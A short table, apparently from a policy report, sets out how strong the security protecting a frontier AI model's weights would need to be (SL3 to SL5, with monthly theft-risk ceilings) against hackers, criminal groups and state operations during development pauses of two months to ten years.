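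| Length and type of pause | Attackers with time to act | Security needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two months | Anyone already inside; individual hackers starting from nothing | At least SL3, with a search for intruders before the pause; no more than 5.1% a month | Whether a state already has access |
| One year | Criminal groups; a full standard operation by a state | SL4 from the first day, or SL5 if the model is a top target; no more than 0.87% a month | Whether the developer can be ready in time |
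| Three years, unilateral | The same, plus top-priority state operations while the model keeps its lead | SL4 or SL5 until rivals catch up, and longer if misuse is the main danger | How quickly the weights lose their value |
| Three years, coordinated | Top-priority state operations, and several standard ones in turn | SL5 within the first few months, with strict temporary measures until then; no more than 0.29% a month | Whether SL5 can be built and would work against the strongest states |
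| Ten years, coordinated | Repeated top-priority operations, including recruits who join during the pause | Better protection than either definition of SL5 provides, with regular rebuilding; no more than 0.09% a month | Whether any defence can last that long |
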